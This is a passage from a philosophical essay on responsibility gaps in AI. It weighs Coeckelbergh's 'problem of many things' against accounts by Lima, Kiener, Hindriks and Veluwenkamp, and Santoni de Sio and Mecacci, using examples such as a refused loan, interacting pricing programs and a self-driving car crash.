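Lima and colleagues argued in 2022 that explainable AI might work against accountability. When a system gives something that looks like a reason, people may see the system as an agent that deserves blame and focus less on its developers. Explanations may also shift blame to the people they are meant to help. If a bank tells an applicant that she would have received the loan with €2,000 more in savings, the refusal can look like her own fault, even if she had no realistic way of saving the money. Developers could exploit both effects.

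*Blaming Humans and Machines* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2023), a later set of three studies with 1,153 participants in total, gives this worry only limited support. Simple explanations did not change how much participants blamed the AI, its developers or its users. When the explanation was openly discriminatory, for example by citing race or gender, participants blamed the developers and users more, but not the AI. However, the researchers cite an earlier study in which a machine's explanation of its mistake reduced the blame people placed on its users, so the effect may depend on the setting. The three studies also did not test whether explanations lead people to blame applicants.

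Coeckelbergh has a good reply to the part of the worry that concerns machines, because he wants a person to give the explanation. A loan officer who says "we counted your income as zero" makes it obvious that the bank is responsible. The reply fails if she only reads out what the system produced, since "your income was too low" still makes the applicant seem responsible. Lima and colleagues' own recommendations would help. They prefer models that people can understand directly to tools that explain a decision afterwards, and they call for binding regulation because companies might otherwise use explanations to avoid responsibility.

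In *Technological Answerability and the Severance Problem* (2021), the philosopher Daniel Tigard proposed instead that engineers design some devices to recognise and respond to people's demands for answers. In 2019 Coeckelbergh doubted that AI understood social life well enough to explain things to people, but that doubt is less convincing now that many people discuss their problems with chatbots every day. His stronger objection is that an answer is worth little unless someone takes responsibility for it. A bank could let its chatbot tell the woman about the blank field and even reopen her application, but the bank would still have to answer for what the chatbot told her. Tigard's devices could therefore be useful without replacing the people who owe the answer. This objection depends on Coeckelbergh's assumption that machines cannot be responsible, which he does not defend in his paper.

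Coeckelbergh concedes that responsibility for AI is sometimes limited and has a tragic side. A model trained on text from the web may reproduce gender bias that built up in the language over generations, and no individual or company had full control over that history. He denies that this excuses inaction, since the people who use the model can still correct some of the bias in a particular application. The refused loan was not tragic in this sense, because the bank could have found the problem by testing one application with a blank income field. Companies might nevertheless describe ordinary negligence of this kind as tragic.

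## Whether many things are a separate problem and leave a responsibility gap

Scholars disagree about whether interacting technologies ever leave nobody responsible. If they sometimes did, a company could more easily pass off negligence as tragedy. Scholars also disagree about whether many things add anything to the problem of many hands.

Few writers discuss the problem of many things by name. *Meaningful human control* (2021) treats it as a further complication of the problem of many hands, because people struggle to trace a harm back to human decisions when AI agents, sensors and processors all affect one another. *AI ethics and systemic risks in finance* cites it to explain why it is hard to hold individuals responsible for events that result from system-wide interactions. The main philosophical accounts of the responsibility gap deal with artificial agents in general, so their implications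 for many things have to be inferred.

### Do all things lead back to hands?

Nissenbaum's account of the problem of many hands already covered technology as well as people. As Cooper and colleagues restate it, the problem has four levels, two of which concern technology. Software often depends on other software that may be unreliable or incompatible. Where hardware is involved, it can be hard to tell whether a harm came from the code, the machine or the interface between them. Coeckelbergh described a very similar problem 23 years after Nissenbaum and called it the problem of many things.

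Llorca Albareda (2025), in *Uncovering the gap*, argues that the responsibility gap in AI reduces either to the problem of many hands or to the older question of whether a collective can be responsible. In an extended abstract with the same title, Llorca Albareda (2024) explains that which of the two it reduces to depends on what kind of agent AI is. If AI is a moral agent that can bear responsibility, he thinks we should understand it as part of a responsible collective. If it is a moral agent that can't bear responsibility, or is not a moral agent at all, the gap reduces to many hands. Coeckelbergh grants machines some agency but doesn't consider them moral agents.

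In the case of many things, any question about responsibility for the parts reduces to a question about people, because only people can be responsible and every part has people who made, maintained or used it. *Delegated agency and moral responsibility in artificial intelligence* (2026) similarly places responsibility with those who design machines and delegate tasks to them.

The obvious reply is that an interaction between parts may have no maker, even if each part has one. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that several AI agents together can behave in ways that none of them does alone, so there may be no single point of failure. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) describes a case in which one agent hands out the work but has little access to the others' reasoning, while each of the others controls its own step without the wider context.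 The paper treats this as a second problem of many hands, among the agents. Coeckelbergh's term "many things" fits better, because on his view these agents are things rather than hands.

The reply is strongest where nobody deliberately connected the parts. Suppose two online shops sell the same rare spare part. The first shop's program always charges 1 percent less than the second shop, and the second shop's program always charges 30 percent more than the first because customers trust the second shop more. Each round multiplies the price by 0.99 × 1.3, or 1.287, so a part that started at €10 costs over €1,500 after 20 rounds. A clinic urgently needs the part and pays that price. Neither program is defective, and neither shop knew about the other's program.

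Even when nobody made an interaction, people can still have had control over it. In this case, each shop chose a rule with no upper limit, and the marketplace let both programs run. These three parties could easily have prevented the interaction.

Llorca Albareda's reduction is right about who can be responsible, but it leaves out what those people could have known. If an engineer builds every part of a greenhouse controller herself, and the heater, vents and humidity sensor interact in a way that kills a neighbour's seedlings, she is the only person who might be responsible. But until she knows which parts interacted and how, nobody can say whether she should have foreseen it, and so whether she met the epistemic condition. Many things can therefore make responsibility uncertain even without many hands.

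Coeckelbergh does think that AI adds something new. His list includes large, complex databases and the criteria used in training, both of which people have to answer for. He adds that AI has a greater impact than other technologies because there are more and more systems and they are everywhere. He doesn't list interactions between parts, but a growing number of systems would make unplanned encounters like the one between the pricing programs more common.

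### An answer from everyone

A long list of contributors usually seems to weaken responsibility. Kiener (2024), in *AI and Responsibility*, argues that harm from AI instead leaves us with an abundance of responsible people. By responsibility he means answerability, and he holds that a person is answerable for a harm if she meets two conditions:

1. She caused the harm or contributed to it.
2. She had an obligation to guard against harm of that type.

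She need not have done anything wrong. Kiener models her case on the philosopher Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who runs over a child through sheer bad luck. It would be callous of the driver to tell the parents that the death had nothing to do with him. He owes them an account of what he did and an assurance that he took care, even if only in a sentence or two.

Kiener supports this with an idea from the legal philosopher John Gardner. If we fail to do what we had reason to do, the reason remains as a reason to do the next best thing. For example, someone who could not take his children to the beach today should take them tomorrow, or at least apologise. The driver can't undo the accident, so answering to the parents is part of the next best thing.

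One of Kiener's examples is in effect a case of many things. Carol designs software that makes a self-driving car speed up when its sensors detect a clear road, but the software sometimes mistakes a brief gap in fog for a clear road. Dan, the car's owner, fits tyres that save fuel but grip poorly on wet roads. One foggy day the car speeds up, skids and crashes. Neither the software nor the tyres alone would have caused the crash. Kiener calls this joint causation and concludes that both Carol and Dan are answerable.

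He does not need to work out how much each of them contributed, which would depend on a disputed theory of causation. Joint causes count for less than causes that would each have been enough alone if causing something means transferring energy to it, but they count for more if it means making a difference, because removing either joint cause would have prevented the crash. A person either is or is not answerable, and a greater contribution can only strengthen her obligation to answer or give the victims reason to ask her first. This partly meets Coeckelbergh's objection that the idea of distributed responsibility leaves open how to distribute it, since victims can demand answers before anyone has divided the blame.

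Kiener's conditions can cover a supplier who never foresaw the combination, depending on the type of harm. Lack of foresight is no excuse by itself, since the lorry driver did not foresee his accident either. A tyre maker has to guard against skidding, so it would be answerable for Dan's crash even if it had never imagined software like Carol's. The service that left the loan applicant's income blank would also owe her an answer, because wrong credit decisions are a normal risk of checking incomes.

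The developer of medical face recognition software is a harder case. She had to guard against misdiagnosis, but probably not against wrongful arrest, so she may not meet the second condition when the police use her software. She could still owe something, because Kiener's conditions are sufficient but not necessary. Kiener also assumes that everyone who develops or uses AI must guard against the risks normally associated with it. This assumption is less convincing for someone who makes an ordinary sensor and does not know that it will be used in an AI system.

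*Does Accountability Require Agency?* (2026) finds a similar uncertainty in a proposal to assign accountability by role. Under that proposal, people can be accountable for harm even if they did everything reasonable to prevent it, but an unrelated citizen on another continent cannot. A supplier at the far end of a long chain falls between these cases, so its accountability is uncertain.

Kiener admits that abundance creates a dilemma. Victims cannot realistically demand answers from everyone, but it would be arbitrary and unjust to single out a few. More parts usually mean more suppliers, which makes the dilemma worse. He suggests that people can help by volunteering to take responsibility, so that nobody has to single them out unfairly. In an AI supply chain, the firm that sells the finished product could promise to answer for every part in it.

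Without a promise of this kind, abundance may not help the victim much. If 20 suppliers each tell her truthfully that their own part worked as intended, she has 20 answers and still doesn't know why she was harmed. Kiener can reply that answerability does not require a detailed explanation, but then his argument can show that many people owe an answer without solving the problem of many things.

### Missing knowledge or misplaced control

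Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023), in *The risks of autonomous machines*, deny that responsibility gaps exist. In their view, either nobody deserves blame for a harm or somebody, such as a designer, manufacturer or regulator, deserves it indirectly.

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024), in *Artificial agents*, go further and argue that the notion of a responsibility gap is incoherent. They define it as a case in which blame is fitting but blaming any human being is impossible. If blame is fitting, they argue, there is a reason to attribute it, and there can be a reason to do something only if doing it is possible. A responsibility gap would therefore require blame to be both possible and impossible.

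This argument rules out only gaps that fit their definition. Da Silva describes a gap as a mismatch between how much responsibility can be attributed under leading theories and how much people strongly feel should be. Such a mismatch is coherent, because people can feel that more responsibility is due than any theory would justify. After a crash that nobody could have prevented, for example, relatives may still feel that someone must be to blame.

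The idea of indirect blame is more useful for the problem of many things. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks distinguish operators, who contribute directly to what an organisation does, from enablers such as designers, safety officers and regulators. In their example, a worker at an industrial plant is injured because safety officers and managers failed to put safety measures in place. The operators have an excuse, but the enablers are to blame for the failure that excuses them. The blame for the Lion Air pilots' ignorance of MCAS likewise falls on Boeing, which had left it out of the manuals.

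Vallor and Vierkant (2024), in *Find the Gap*, give another reason not to treat ignorance as a general excuse. They cite evidence from cognitive science that people face similar limits in understanding and controlling their own actions, even without AI. If such limits always removed responsibility, people would be responsible for very little.

Veluwenkamp (2025), in *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be*, keeps the term "responsibility gap" but splits the concept in two. An epistemic responsibility gap is the difficulty of identifying who is to blame. A control misalignment is a problem with how control is distributed, whether or not anyone knows whom to blame.

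One way to tell which description fits the problem of many things is to suppose that investigators have perfect records. These would reveal most hidden faults and false inputs, so those are mostly epistemic gaps. Perfect records would help less with the hospital alarm that did not respond to the monitor's readings. Investigators would know exactly why it failed, but they might still find that nobody had the job of testing the two products together, which is a problem of control that existed before any patient came to harm.

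Coeckelbergh's discussion of the problem of many things is mostly about finding out which parts and people contributed, so the epistemic description fits his argument better. Describing it as misplaced control fits joint failures, which he mentions only briefly as problems with connections and interfaces.

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks's notion of a control gap needs some adjustment to fit joint failures. An artificial agent has a control gap if it has less control than it needs to keep the risk to others morally acceptable, and its enablers have a duty to close the gap. But the monitor and the alarm could each be acceptably safe when used with other products. The duty to assess the two together most plausibly falls on the hospital or whoever sold it the combination. If even careful testing would not have revealed the danger, nobody is to blame and the harm was an accident.

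### Which responsibilities suffer most

The dispute so far has mostly been about blame. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, argue that blame is only one of four kinds of responsibility that AI can weaken. Their example is a car whose driver relies on one company's automated system, a second company's digital technology, a third company's machine learning, and data from other drivers. Separate agencies set the standards, regulate traffic, and license drivers. This network can make responsibility harder to assign because it includes more people and creates new kinds of interaction.

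They add that bureaucracies and companies can produce such gaps without learning machines. Their account therefore fits the Lion Air crash better than Matthias's does. The effects in the last column of the table are inferences from their definitions.

| Gap | What is missing | Likely effect of many things |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone who deserves blame | Each supplier can say that her own part worked |
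| Moral accountability | People's ability to explain their actions to one another | A user can explain her own step but not what the other parts did |
| Public accountability | Public bodies' ability to explain their decisions to citizens | Citizens cannot tell whose data or software caused a mistake |
| Active responsibility | People who know their duty to prevent harm and are able and willing to fulfil it | Nobody checks how the parts work together |

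The problem of many things probably widens the last gap more than the others. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci divide this gap into two problems. Some people do not realise they have a duty, such as a manager who thinks the harmful effects of her product are not her concern. Others know their duty but lack the training or motivation to fulfil it. A joint failure can happen even when every engineer knows her duties and carries them out well, if none of those duties covers the connection between the parts. Teaching the engineers more about ethics would not fix this, because someone has to make one of them responsible for the connection.

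The effect on culpability is more mixed. Someone may be culpable for a hidden fault even if nobody can identify them. Joint failures can give people a valid excuse, but often only because a manager or customer neglected to have the combination tested, and that person may then be to blame.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also reply to Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller, who compare AI to bridges. Bridges sometimes collapse although nobody was culpable, and society accepts this if the builders took all reasonable precautions. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that some culpability gaps are acceptable, but object that it is still unclear what counts as reasonable care for AI. The problem of many things strengthens their objection, because standards would have to cover both each part and how one firm's product should handle missing or delayed data from another's.

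### If machines could share responsibility

Not everyone shares Coeckelbergh's assumption that machines cannot be responsible. He cites David Gunkel for the idea of spreading responsibility across a network of humans and machines, and Hanson, who follows the sociologist Bruno Latour in attributing responsibility to cyborgs and to networks of people and things. Coeckelbergh sets these proposals aside and leaves open whether machines lack responsibility by nature or only by social convention.

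Brey (2014) takes the middle position that artefacts play important moral roles but are not moral agents. Coeckelbergh could accept this without changing his argument, since he already allows that things contribute to harm and shape what people do.

Christian List's proposal would require a bigger change. Danaher (2022) explains in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* that List thinks we could treat some AI systems like group agents, such as companies, and attribute a form of moral and legal responsibility to them. If he is right, Coeckelbergh's assumption is false, and investigators would no longer always have to trace a harm back to a person.

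The damage to the argument would be limited, however, because a sensor or a tyre is nothing like a group agent. Investigators would still have to find the people behind such parts. They would also have to decide which parts belong to the AI, since they could not hold a driving system responsible without knowing whether it included the braking rule.

Hanson's view is a greater threat. If the whole network of people and things is responsible, investigators do not need to trace each part to a person to say who is responsible. They would still need to for practical reasons, because a network cannot reopen a loan application or redesign a sensor. Coeckelbergh's demand for a human explanation would also be weaker, since it relies on the same assumption about machines. If the bank's AI system could owe the loan applicant reasons, he would need another argument for why she is entitled to hear them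 from a person.
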